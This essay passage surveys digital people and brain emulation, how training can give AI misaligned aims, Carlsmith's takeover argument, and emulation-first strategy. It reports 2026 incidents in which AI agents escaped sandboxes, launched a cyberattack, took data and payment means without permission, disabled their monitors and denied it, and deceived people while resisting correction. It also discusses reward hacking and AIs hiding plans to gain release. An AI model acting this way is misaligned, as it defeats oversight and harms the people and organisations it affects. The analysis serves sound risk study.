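Digital people could also experiment on themselves easily. Someone considering meditation could have a copy try it for three years, which would take 11 days at 100 times human speed. If the copy thrived, the original could take up meditation too or make all future copies from that one. Social scientists could pay New Yorkers to create copies who moved to Chicago, then compare each copy with its original, since the two had been identical until the move. Karnofsky thinks copies would cooperate because they shared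 the original's goals, because someone paid them, or because they regarded the original as themselves. Good results would depend on real consent, since whoever controls a digital person's environment could force the experiment on them.

Digital people could also live anywhere a computer has materials, energy and cooling, including places where humans can't live. All three are plentiful in space. Karnofsky therefore expects digital people to outnumber biological humans, perhaps quickly, and to become the dominant political and military force.

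Large numbers alone would not put digital people in charge. If the owner of a server could alter or delete everyone on it, the owner would still be in control, even if digital people did the work. They would lead only if they had rights, or enough power to protect themselves. Speed might help them gain that power. At 100 times human speed, they would have a year to discuss an event in less than four days of biological humans' time.

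### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to describe such a society. He calls emulated people "ems" and assumes that emulation arrives before AI built from scratch can do most human jobs. He then uses ordinary economics and social science to predict what would follow.

Digital people would first drive down wages. Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year and a digital lawyer costs $20,000 a year to run. With one good lawyer's permission, a firm can make another copy and keep most of the difference. Firms keep making copies until a digital lawyer's pay falls to about $20,000. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper, pay falls to $2,000, which is too little for a biological human to live on. The economy's total income could still be enormous because there would be so many workers.

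The same competition determines who gets copied. Employers want the best lawyer or engineer available, and that person can be copied as often as needed, so the second best may get no work. Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans and to form large clans of near-identical people. In his scenario, ems work most of the time and own little, but virtual food, housing and scenery cost almost nothing, and he doesn't assume they would be unhappy.

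Biological humans would stop working and live on their investments. Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, so a $1,000 investment that grew at the same rate would be worth about $4 million after a year. People who owned nothing when the change began would depend on insurance, charity or the state.

The wage argument assumes that anyone who can profit from a copy is allowed to make one. If digital people controlled their own copying, a clan could limit its numbers to keep its pay up, at least until a rival clan undercut it. Laws could also require a guaranteed income for each new copy, much as the rules in Karnofsky's illustration require a long prepaid contract with a server company. The argument also depends on cheap hardware. If the hardware for one emulated brain cost a billion dollars and lasted five years, an em would cost $200 million a year before electricity, about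 two thousand times the human lawyer's salary.

The humans' position looks as fragile as that of Duvenaud's owners of obedient AIs. The humans' property rights would only have to hold for a year or two, because Hanson expects the era to end by then, but a fast em would experience that time as centuries or more. Millions of researchers with that much time might well learn to edit minds or build better AI. Hanson's picture of recognisably human workers might then describe only the beginning of the era.

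Long doubts that digital people would get even that far. If advanced AI comes first, as Karnofsky expects, AI systems could already do the work by the time digital people were possible, without simulating glia and neurotransmitters. People might still become digital to live longer, or for the sake of social science, but employers would have little reason to hire them. Long offers this as speculation and had not checked how Hanson might reply. The problem doesn't arise in Hanson's book because he assumes that emulation comes first.

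Karnofsky allows for a world in which AI systems have the skills while digital beings with few skills have the experiences that matter morally. He suggests thinking of each digital person in that world as a team of both. Most of what he says about growth and expansion into space would then still hold. But it doesn't follow that digital people would lead, because the AI half of each team might make the decisions.

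## Misaligned AI: how it would come to run things and what it might want

If misaligned AI made the decisions, the future would depend on objectives that its makers never intended and that conflict with human interests. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky calls such objectives "aims", but he uses the word in a minimal sense. The chess computer Deep Blue aims for checkmate in that it works out where each move could lead and picks the moves that fit a winning plan. It does this without human-like desires, and a misaligned AI could likewise have aims without feelings or consciousness.

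AI can do a lot of harm without being misaligned. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares misaligned AI to an employee who steals from the company, not to one who gives a bad presentation. He also imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but during certain storms it supplies only A. Town B could lose power for several different reasons.

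| Kind of failure | Why town B loses power | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI | The AI wrongly predicts that B needs no electricity | Better information or more skill |
| Misused AI | A criminal gets access and tells the AI to cut B off | Keeping the criminal out |
| Obedient AI, bad ruler | The government orders the AI to punish B | A different government |
| Misaligned AI | Training gave the AI an aim that ignores B during storms | Changing what the AI aims for |

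Neither better information nor a better government would help in the last case, because the AI is competently pursuing the wrong thing. Karnofsky treats bad rulers as a separate danger in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. Even if its AI followed every order, a country whose AI was a few months ahead might gain technology effectively hundreds of years ahead of everyone else's.

The misaligned grid is harmful but doesn't threaten humanity. Carlsmith worries about systems that also try to gain or keep power their designers never meant them to have, for instance by resisting engineers' attempts to correct them. Preventing this doesn't require AI to share every human value. A cleaning robot doesn't need to share its owner's politics, and Karnofsky would count it as a success if powerful AI worked on cures for cancer without aiming to bring down civilisation.

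### How training can instil the wrong aim

Developers who train an AI by trial and error can reward it only on the basis of what they see and believe. Suppose a judge marks an AI's answers to 100 questions but has the wrong answer to five of them. An AI that answers honestly earns 95 rewards, while one that works out what the judge believes and repeats it earns 100. Training therefore favours the second AI, even though the judge wanted honesty. Karnofsky considers having a panel check every hundredth answer, but this would reward the AI for convincing the panel.

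Much simpler systems have made the same kind of mistake. Developers rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same blocks over and over. Another AI, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, moved its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it was grasping the object.

An AI can also learn the wrong aim when every reward is correct. Carlsmith borrows the example of an AI that learns to escape from mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It might learn to find exits or to find green arrows, and it would get a perfect score either way. The difference appears only when somebody moves the arrow away from the exit. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues more generally that training on behaviour is a very imprecise way to choose a goal, because many possible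 goals fit the same outward behaviour.

Human evolution is the usual analogy. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who care about sex, status and comfort, and who use birth control. Researchers have seen something similar in a simulation where trees hid creatures from predators. The creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

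Karnofsky applies this reasoning to an AI that developers train to advance technology or make money:

1. The AI's successful projects often leave it in control of more electric power.
2. So it tends to receive a reward whenever it gains electric power, and "get more electric power" fits its record of rewards about as well as "advance technology" does.
3. It starts to aim directly for electric power. While it is weak, this produces much the same behaviour as the intended aim, so nobody notices.
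4. Once it is powerful, it can increase its supply in ways that do nothing for anybody else.

The example shows that an unintended aim could survive training, but not that training would select it, since the intended aim also fits the record. Carlsmith calls the frequency of such failures an open empirical question and gives reasons on both sides. A substitute aim may be simpler to learn or bring quicker rewards, but the AI that scores best may be the one that really cares about what the developers are measuring.

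Developers can't tell whether an AI wants to help just by watching it behave well. An AI that understands its situation and has almost any long-term aim can see that good behaviour will get it released and give it more influence. It would then pass the same tests as an AI that wanted to help.

### The argument for takeover

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three abilities. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. He argues that by 2070:

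1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent likely).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power on a scale that does, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
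5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The first three multiply to about 21 per cent. Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021 was about 5 per cent, so he must have given the last three together a chance of roughly one in four. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls these numbers highly unstable and notes that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

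The philosopher Leonard Dung goes further and concludes from four similar premises that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Such an unqualified prediction requires each premise to be nearly certain. Even if each were 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be only about two in three.

**Building the systems.** Carlsmith takes his first figure, 65 per cent, from forecasts that he doesn't defend in the report. It requires AI to outperform humans only at some tasks that bring power. An AI that was superb at most of a job and useless at the rest could therefore still qualify, although the same unevenness threatens Karnofsky's growth loop with a bottleneck. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were already planning and carrying out attacks on real computer systems, so Carlsmith's estimate now looks cautious.

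**Wanting to build them.** People might get most of the benefits from narrow tools. To run a company, one system could forecast profits, another could propose plans, a third could predict whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide it into tasks. None of them would be trying to maximise profit. Carlsmith answers that the combined system would still plan as a single agent does. People could check the work between steps, but that would slow it down, and competitors might stop checking. It seems right that competition would push firms to drop the checks, though they would have a reason to keep them if removing them led to expensive accidents.

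**Making them safe.** One critic of Dung's paper argues that present-day language models mostly do what people ask, and that developers can fix the exceptions. If researchers managed to align a human-level AI, they could use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. Dung replies that the hard part is getting an AI to adopt human wishes as its own, not getting it to understand them. A more capable system might also find that it gets more reward by deceiving its raters than by obeying them. The critic's proposal is still a serious reason for hope, and part of why 40 per cent is not an unreasonably low figure for this premise. But it depends on people being able to check the first AI helpers well, because a misaligned helper could pass its faults on to every system it helped to build.

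**Seeking power.** Power is useful for nearly any aim. An AI that wants more electricity or more scientific discoveries will get more of them if it has money and computers and nobody can switch it off. OpenAI trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for staying hidden or spotting opponents, yet they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them.

One objection is that humans make plans too, and most never try to take over anything. Carlsmith thinks this is largely because it would be difficult and require large sacrifices. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A better objection is that training might teach an AI to leave power grabs out of its plans altogether, much as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith accepts that this may be possible. But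 the AI would have to leave them out every time, even though it understood that power would help it.

People might use such a system despite the danger. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people, and that design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. Many people would know that the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance, but somebody would still use them during a pandemic.

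### Whether AI systems would win

Bostrom and others have described a single superintelligent AI that outwits everybody. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than humans could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company develops an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do remotely. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Through the growth loop, there might soon be billions of copies.

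Karnofsky assumes in this essay that the copies work together against humans, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. His calculation shows only that hostile AIs would not need to be superintelligent. They would also start without bodies, on machines that people can turn off. He replies that they could wait, as rebels do before a revolution, while people put them in charge of companies, robots and weapons. They could also recruit human allies to hold property for them. He grants that if their intentions became obvious early, people could shut down the few sites that housed most of the servers. So a very large number of copies would have to keep their plans secret for a long time.

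Carlsmith thinks people may well notice smaller failures and correct them in time. He points out that people have held back from human cloning and, after several accidents, from much nuclear power. But he doubts that warnings will be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on it in the 1980s, and the problem is still growing. Also, training an AI system not to lie may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. Accidents would then become rarer as the systems got better at hiding things, and Karnofsky expects many people to take this as a sign of safety.

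Karnofsky would not rely on rival AIs to keep one another in check, since similar training methods could give them similar aims. Even AIs with different aims might find it easier to strike a deal with each other than with humans, and divide the world afterwards.

Dung's critic makes a stronger case that misaligned AIs would also make deals with humans. Agents with different goals usually trade instead of fighting, because war destroys things both sides want. In standard economic models of war, the parties already care nothing for each other and may be unequal in strength, yet war is still not the normal outcome.

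Suppose AIs and humans can either divide up everything there is to own or fight a war for all of it, in which each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the total. If both sides know that the AIs have a 99 per cent chance of winning, the AIs can expect 99 − 10 = 89 per cent from fighting, and the humans can expect 1 − 10 = −9 per cent. Both would do better with any settlement that gave the AIs between 89 and 100 per cent. But if the humans believe they have a 50 per cent chance, they will hold out for 50 − 10 = 40 per cent, while the AIs still insist on 89. The two demands add up to 129 per cent, so the sides go to war even though neither wanted to.

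Another participant in the same discussion thinks such misjudgements are likely, because nobody has experience of wars between humans and AIs. He also thinks humans could not know whether the AIs would keep the bargain once they had grown stronger, and that people who consumed a lot and produced little would be a tempting target. The critic answers that humans already misjudge one another, yet most of them are not at war at any given time. He accepts that a war with AIs is plausible, but sees no reason to treat it as the default.

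He may be right, but peace might not leave humans in the lead. In the peaceful version of the example, humans end up with at most 11 per cent, and keep it only as long as the AIs respect the agreement. The argument from trade is therefore a much better answer to predictions of extinction than to Carlsmith's fifth premise. Carlsmith mentions the possibility of sharing power with misaligned AIs but doubts that it would be stable.

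His sixth premise would be false if the AIs made good use of the future. He leaves that possibility open, but says that people should share power with AI only if they choose to and understand what they are doing.

### What misaligned systems might want

Karnofsky suggests several aims that training might produce. What each would mean for humans is more speculative.

| Aim | What the AI might do | What it could mean for humans |
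|---|---|---|
| Science for its own sake | Fill the galaxy with settlements devoted to research | Tolerance if people are worth studying or help with the work, otherwise competition for materials |
| Power and resources | Bring the whole galaxy under its control | Containment at least, because people are rivals |
| Something arbitrary, such as electric power | Build as many power stations as it can | Possibly extinction as a side effect, because people are of no use |
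| A distorted human value, such as recorded approval | Produce as many records of approval as it can | Containment under close management, or no role at all if it can forge the records |

The last row is the most ambiguous. An AI that cared about real people's approval would have a reason to keep people alive, but also a reason to control what they think. An AI that cared only about the records would have neither reason.

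Whether humans survive may depend more on how strong the AI is than on what it wants. Karnofsky finds it unclear whether victorious AIs would kill people or just stop them from interfering. In a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant argues that a fairly weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict, while a very powerful one could make humans harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources. (A trillionth of today's world economy is about $100.) Even a tiny concern for people might then be enough to save them, though they could still die because nobody was protecting them, for example if rapid industrial growth ruined the climate. On this view, extinction is most likely either early, when the AIs are still vulnerable, or as a by-product of what they build.

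An AI that cares only about finishing today's task has little reason to spend years gathering power, although a very capable one could do a great deal of damage in a day. Carlsmith expects people to want AIs with longer-term aims anyway, to run companies and long scientific projects.

### What AI systems did in 2026

A lasting aim would be easiest to recognise if a system pursued it across unrelated tasks, even when this made the system worse at them. In most of the incidents that developers and evaluators reported in 2026, agents instead broke limits to complete a task, and sometimes hid that they had done so.

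In the best-known case, from July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). If the agents acted together, as this account suggests, the attack is some evidence for the cooperation that Karnofsky had to assume. It is much weaker evidence of a shared long-term aim, because the agents may have been pursuing something that mattered only for their tests.

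In October OpenAI disclosed four earlier cases, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details:

- An agent paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Its own notes raised the question of permission and then argued the question away.
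- An agent looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators.
- An agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its request.
- An agent connected to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. It went on developing its method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over.

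The first three agents were still doing their jobs, however badly. The fourth agent's behavior comes closer to suggesting a lasting aim, since the connection no longer served the task, but it might equally have been a habit the agent was never told to stop. In the hospital case, another AI graded the answers and marked some of them correct without consistently reporting the violation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, suspects that something similar lay behind the Hugging Face attack. He argues that when a grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to happen again. This is the same mechanism as the mistaken judge, but nobody has shown that it caused the attack.

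Anthropic's systems have also gone beyond their instructions. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen agents from OpenAI and Anthropic take unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed on 23 October, in which its model Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer during a test by the institute. The model was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This persistence is worrying for anyone who hopes to correct such systems while they are running, although Mythos 5 was still pursuing the test's objective.

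Another of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia on 18 July. Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so this looks more like poor judgement than a hidden purpose.

The published cases are a small part of the total. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out in total.

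On 28 September OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the model was much better at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Here people noticed a problem and held the model back before release, as Carlsmith hoped they would. The June cases are less encouraging, because OpenAI did not discover three of the four until August or September.

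Within eight days of that decision, two other OpenAI agents had interfered with tools meant to monitor them. The Korea Times reports that on 3 October an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI could not say whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The first agent may simply have been obeying the instruction not to send messages. The second agent's denial is harder to explain that way, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the agent wanted beyond that coding job.

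## Which is likelier to come first, and whether the order matters

Misaligned AI could develop from systems that companies already sell, whereas nobody has yet fully emulated a worm. Most forecasters therefore expect AI to come first. Some researchers have argued for trying to reverse the order, because digital people might be better than biological humans at making powerful AI safe.

### Forecasts for the two technologies

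In 2021, Karnofsky estimated in *AI Timelines* on Cold Takes that transformative AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50 per cent chance by 2060 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100.

Newer forecasts of human-level AI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concerns AI that could do most office work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction), sets a harder test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For emulation, Schons gives a rough date of his own, and members of the public have been forecasting one since 2019 on the website Metaculus, in *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*

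| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% chance by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Schons | Somebody emulates a generic human brain | Late 2040s, but possibly 20 to 50 years later |
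| Metaculus (October 2025) | Somebody emulates a human brain in full | Median 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207 |

If the institute's experts and Schons are both right, AI and emulation could arrive within a few years of each other. But the experts' date may be too late, because the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Schons assumes generous funding and earlier success with a much smaller brain. His date is also for a model built from many people's data, and he expects copies with a specific person's memories and personality to take longer.

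*Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) gives a more general reason to distrust early dates for emulation: most forecasts cover only some of the technologies it needs, and one slow technology among the rest could delay it.

Few forecasters expect emulation to come first. In October 2025 the 434 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) put the chance at 1 per cent. Even without AGI, emulation doesn't look imminent. A small play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38 per cent.

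### Why most writers expect AI first

Part of the reason is money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post by the user djbinder, estimates that fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, with funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions. More money would help emulation, but much of the work is preparing and scanning tissue, which takes time however many people do it. Schons expects AI to speed up some stages enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent stages.

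Bostrom gave another reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, he thought AI would probably arrive first even if emulation research went quickly, because partial emulations could lead to AI that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person. Bostrom calls this neuromorphic AI.

Emulation could still arrive suddenly. Katja Grace observed in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of the book, that most technologies improve gradually as people learn to design them. Emulation would copy a design that already exists, so it might be of little use until the copy was nearly complete. She compared it to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology, where getting better at picking locks produces no nanotechnology until the door opens.

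Christiano replied that researchers can also learn useful principles from a brain they cannot yet copy. Those principles could speed up AI development well before a full emulation worked, which makes emulation less likely to come first. But he allowed that if brain scanning and computing improved a great deal while scientists still understood very little about the brain, a complete copy might work before anybody could explain why.

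Christiano's exception looks unlikely if an emulation has to learn, because the emulation would then need rules for how its connections change. djbinder writes that without such rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Working out the rules would require the kind of understanding that the exception leaves out.

### How AI could lead to digital people

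Even if automated research shortened the wait for digital people, as Karnofsky expected, the physical work would still take time. djbinder estimates how long each stage would need:

1. Researchers learn how neurons respond to signals and change over time. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature, and at least two batches would probably be necessary, so this takes three to 12 months.
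2. They scan and emulate at least one mouse and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. This takes two to four months.
3. They scan and reconstruct a human brain, which takes another two to four months.

Most of these steps have to happen in order, so the total is between seven and 20 months. The fastest version would need about $10 billion of equipment, and almost everything would have to work the first time. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later found that they had failed to record an important molecule, they would need another brain. djbinder thinks emulation could well take several years after human-level AI. The figures are rough, and the author says in a note to the post that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the detailed arithmetic.

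An early emulation might also seem more successful than it was. If its rules for learning were slightly wrong, it could recognise its family and hold a normal conversation, then gradually become a different person. djbinder compares this to the effects of long-term drug use. Finding the problem could require months of observation, so a cautious project would take longer than the estimate suggests.

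The first digital people would also be expensive to run. djbinder's central estimate is that one would need 20,000 H100 chips, which are used for AI, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour. It could run up to about five times faster than a human. At that speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Metaculus forecasters give a similar median for the first emulation, $7,620 per hour of experience, but their range is $138 to $381,000.

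The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. All the AI chips that djbinder expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations. Karnofsky and Hanson imagined huge populations of digital people thinking many times faster than humans. Much cheaper hardware could eventually make that possible, but it would make AI cheaper too. This supports Long's doubt that employers would have much use for digital people if AI came first.

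On this timetable, digital people and misaligned AI could be successive stages as well as rivals. AI would already be doing most of the work when the first digital people arrived, so they could not take the lead just by working better than everyone else. If the AI obeyed humans, humans could use it to create digital people, then share power with them or become digital themselves. If misaligned AI had already taken control, it would decide whether digital people ever existed. But digital people might also arrive after AI that can do research and before AI that can overpower everyone, and then they could still affect how the more powerful AI turned out.

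### The case for emulation first

Anna Salamon argued for an emulation-first strategy in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She didn't expect a world of emulations to last, because if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. The value of the strategy therefore depends on whether they would also design it more safely.

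Her main reason for thinking so is that an emulation would start with a particular person's values. People also know far more about how humans behave than about how a new kind of AI would, so they could prepare laws and safeguards before the first emulation existed.

Emulations might also have more time to think. Salamon imagines an arms race in which one country is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before the rival caught up. But at djbinder's maximum of five times human speed, the same lead would give them only 20 years, and a six-month lead would give them two and a half.

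Faster chips would help emulated researchers keep up with AI. Computers become more powerful every year, while biological researchers' brains stay the same. Emulations could move to the new chips and speed up too, so from their point of view computers would not be getting faster.

Salamon adds that an organisation could restart an emulation from a saved copy and test the same person in many situations. It could then give that person a narrow role in a system designed to catch mistakes. She recognises that people might object to this on moral grounds, and that a dictator could use the same technique to keep restoring the most loyal version of a person.

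Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared emulation with AI built from scratch and with brain-inspired AI. He argued that as a system becomes more like a brain, its design becomes messier, which makes it harder to give the system the values its makers choose. But a very close copy of a person already has that person's values, including compassion if they had any. Eth therefore drew expected safety as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as designers borrow more from the brain, with brain-inspired AI near the bottom of the curve, then rises steeply as they approach a complete copy and is highest for emulation.

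He gives several reasons for ranking emulation above AI built from scratch. Psychologists and psychiatrists know something about identifying dangerous people. Brains can tolerate small errors, and their tangled design would slow attempts to make an emulation much more intelligent. Even a malicious emulation would at first be one more mind of roughly human ability, and none of the billions of existing humans has taken over the world. Society could also choose unusually ethical and capable people to copy, then ask them to work on AI safety.

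Some of these reasons are weaker than others. A malicious emulation could copy itself, as Salamon herself mentions, and a million copies with the same aims are much more dangerous than one person. The claim about small errors is true of some kinds of damage, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. But djbinder points out that small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and personality, and concludes that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". Psychiatric tests could reveal an obvious disorder on the first day but might miss a slow change in values.

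The people who choose whom to copy may not care about ethics. Eth concedes that in the economy Hanson describes, employers would copy the most profitable workers, and that fierce competition might lead firms to treat AI safety as nonessential. But Hanson also expects those workers to be more patient than most people today and to make fewer mistakes, both of which would help.

djbinder also questions whether a copied human would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can inspect an AI model's internal workings much more closely than a brain's, and they will have spent far more effort on training and testing it. The incidents of 2026 suggest that those efforts still miss a great deal. But humans have often abused power too, and none has ever lived as a collection of accelerated copies.

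### Bostrom's objection that there would be two dangerous transitions

Bostrom argues, as Eth explains, that humanity would still face the dangers of powerful AI if emulation came first. The structure of the human brain limits how far an emulation can improve, so AI built from scratch would eventually overtake it. People would therefore have to survive the arrival of emulation and later that of AI. If AI came first and turned out to be safe, it could then help people develop emulation.

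According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of this part of the book, Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition less dangerous, but he was unsure whether this would still be an advantage after adding the risk of a second transition. The case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who doubt that biological humans can solve the alignment problem, or who expect the two technologies to arrive at about the same time. The forecasts give little support to that expectation.

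Suppose, to illustrate the argument with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if AI comes first. If emulation comes first, its arrival carries a 10 per cent risk. In the 90 per cent of cases without a catastrophe at that stage, emulated researchers make AI more safely, cutting the risk from AI to 15 per cent. Brain-inspired AI carries a 40 per cent risk.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
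|---|---|---|
| AI comes first | 30% | 30% |
| Emulation comes first, then AI | 10% + (90% × 15%) | 23.5% |
| The emulation effort has an even chance of producing brain-inspired AI instead | (50% × 23.5%) + (50% × 40%) | About 32% |

On these numbers, emulation first is safer despite the extra transition. This result depends on the emulated researchers reducing the risk from AI to below about 22 per cent. If they reduced it only to 25 per cent, the total risk would be 32.5 per cent, and emulation first would be more dangerous than AI first.

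The advantage also disappears if trying for emulation is too likely to lead to brain-inspired AI. In the example, the attempt lowers the total risk only if that chance is below 39 per cent.

Most forecasters think the most likely result is that somebody builds AI from scratch before brain research produces anything decisive, but the table leaves this out. Suppose an emulation programme has a 5 per cent chance of producing emulation first and a 10 per cent chance of producing brain-inspired AI first. In the other 85 per cent of cases, ordinary AI arrives first. The total risk is then (5% × 23.5%) + (10% × 40%) + (85% × 30%), or about 30.7 per cent. That is slightly worse than the 30 per cent risk from ordinary AI alone, even though emulation is the safest outcome. With these risks, the programme helps only if it is more than about one and a half times as likely to produce emulation first as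 brain-inspired AI. That ratio matters more than how good emulation would be if it succeeded, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Salamon was least certain about this part of her proposal. Emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and more computational neuroscience, all of which could also help people build brain-inspired AI. Eth proposed supporting research selectively. He argued for developing tiny probes that could record activity inside living brains, because emulation would need that detail more than brain-inspired AI would. A commenter on the 2053 prediction market, who links to Eth's paper as his own, has since become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before human-level AI.

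*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the worry further, arguing that any project able to emulate a complete human would have learned how to reproduce important parts of human intelligence some time earlier. AI developers could use that knowledge immediately, before a complete emulation existed. Secrecy might prevent this, but a large scientific project would have to keep its results secret for many years.

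Gaps in the data are another problem, because researchers could fill them with machine learning, adjusting the model until it performed well. Checking that a model is capable is much easier than checking that it thinks and learns as a human does, so they might end up with something that resembles a person for half a minute and then gradually departs from human values. Such a system would belong near the bottom of Eth's curve, even if its makers called it an emulation.

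A commenter who works on AI alignment agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but defends mapping the brain's connections. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning method, and that small laboratories are already finding out how it works. Human drives such as compassion depend on a different part of the brain, which has a few thousand groups of neurons. Scientists characterise only about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries at that pace. A complete map could show which groups to study first. That might help people design AI with better motives, without revealing much that would make AI more capable.

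The article's author replies that the argument was not mainly about projects that only map connections, and is unsure how much those would help AI developers. The author and the commenter also disagree about what safety research is for. The author mainly wants to delay powerful AI, and now thinks that even a theoretical paper they co-wrote probably shouldn't have been published. The commenter expects somebody to build it eventually and will accept a small acceleration in return for progress on alignment. His position seems more reasonable for mapping, where the possible benefit is specific, than for a full emulation programme, which would also have to study the learning method.

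At present levels of spending, both the danger and the benefit may be small. djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists would bring AI forward by about a day and emulation by only about nine days, because AI could later redo most of the emulation work. This suggests that a modest increase in funding would be very unlikely to change which technology came first. It doesn't refute the argument about harm, which concerns a project that gets close to success.

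A more realistic plan, which Salamon also mentions, would use limited AI to create emulations, then have the emulations help design more powerful AI. Emulations would not have to reach human-level intelligence before AI does, but developers everywhere would have to stop improving their systems for a year or more while the emulations were being built. djbinder guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10 per cent chance that governments could agree on such a pause if they were, which gives a combined chance of 1 per cent. The pause would also give biological humans more time to work on safety, and they could start immediately, without waiting for a brain to be scanned.

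## Lock-in: how a civilisation could stay fixed for millions of years or more

Whether digital people or misaligned AI takes the lead matters far more if that lead can last. Karnofsky thinks lock-in could plausibly keep a society's rulers or dominant ideologies fixed for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism", where such features keep changing over decades, centuries or millennia.

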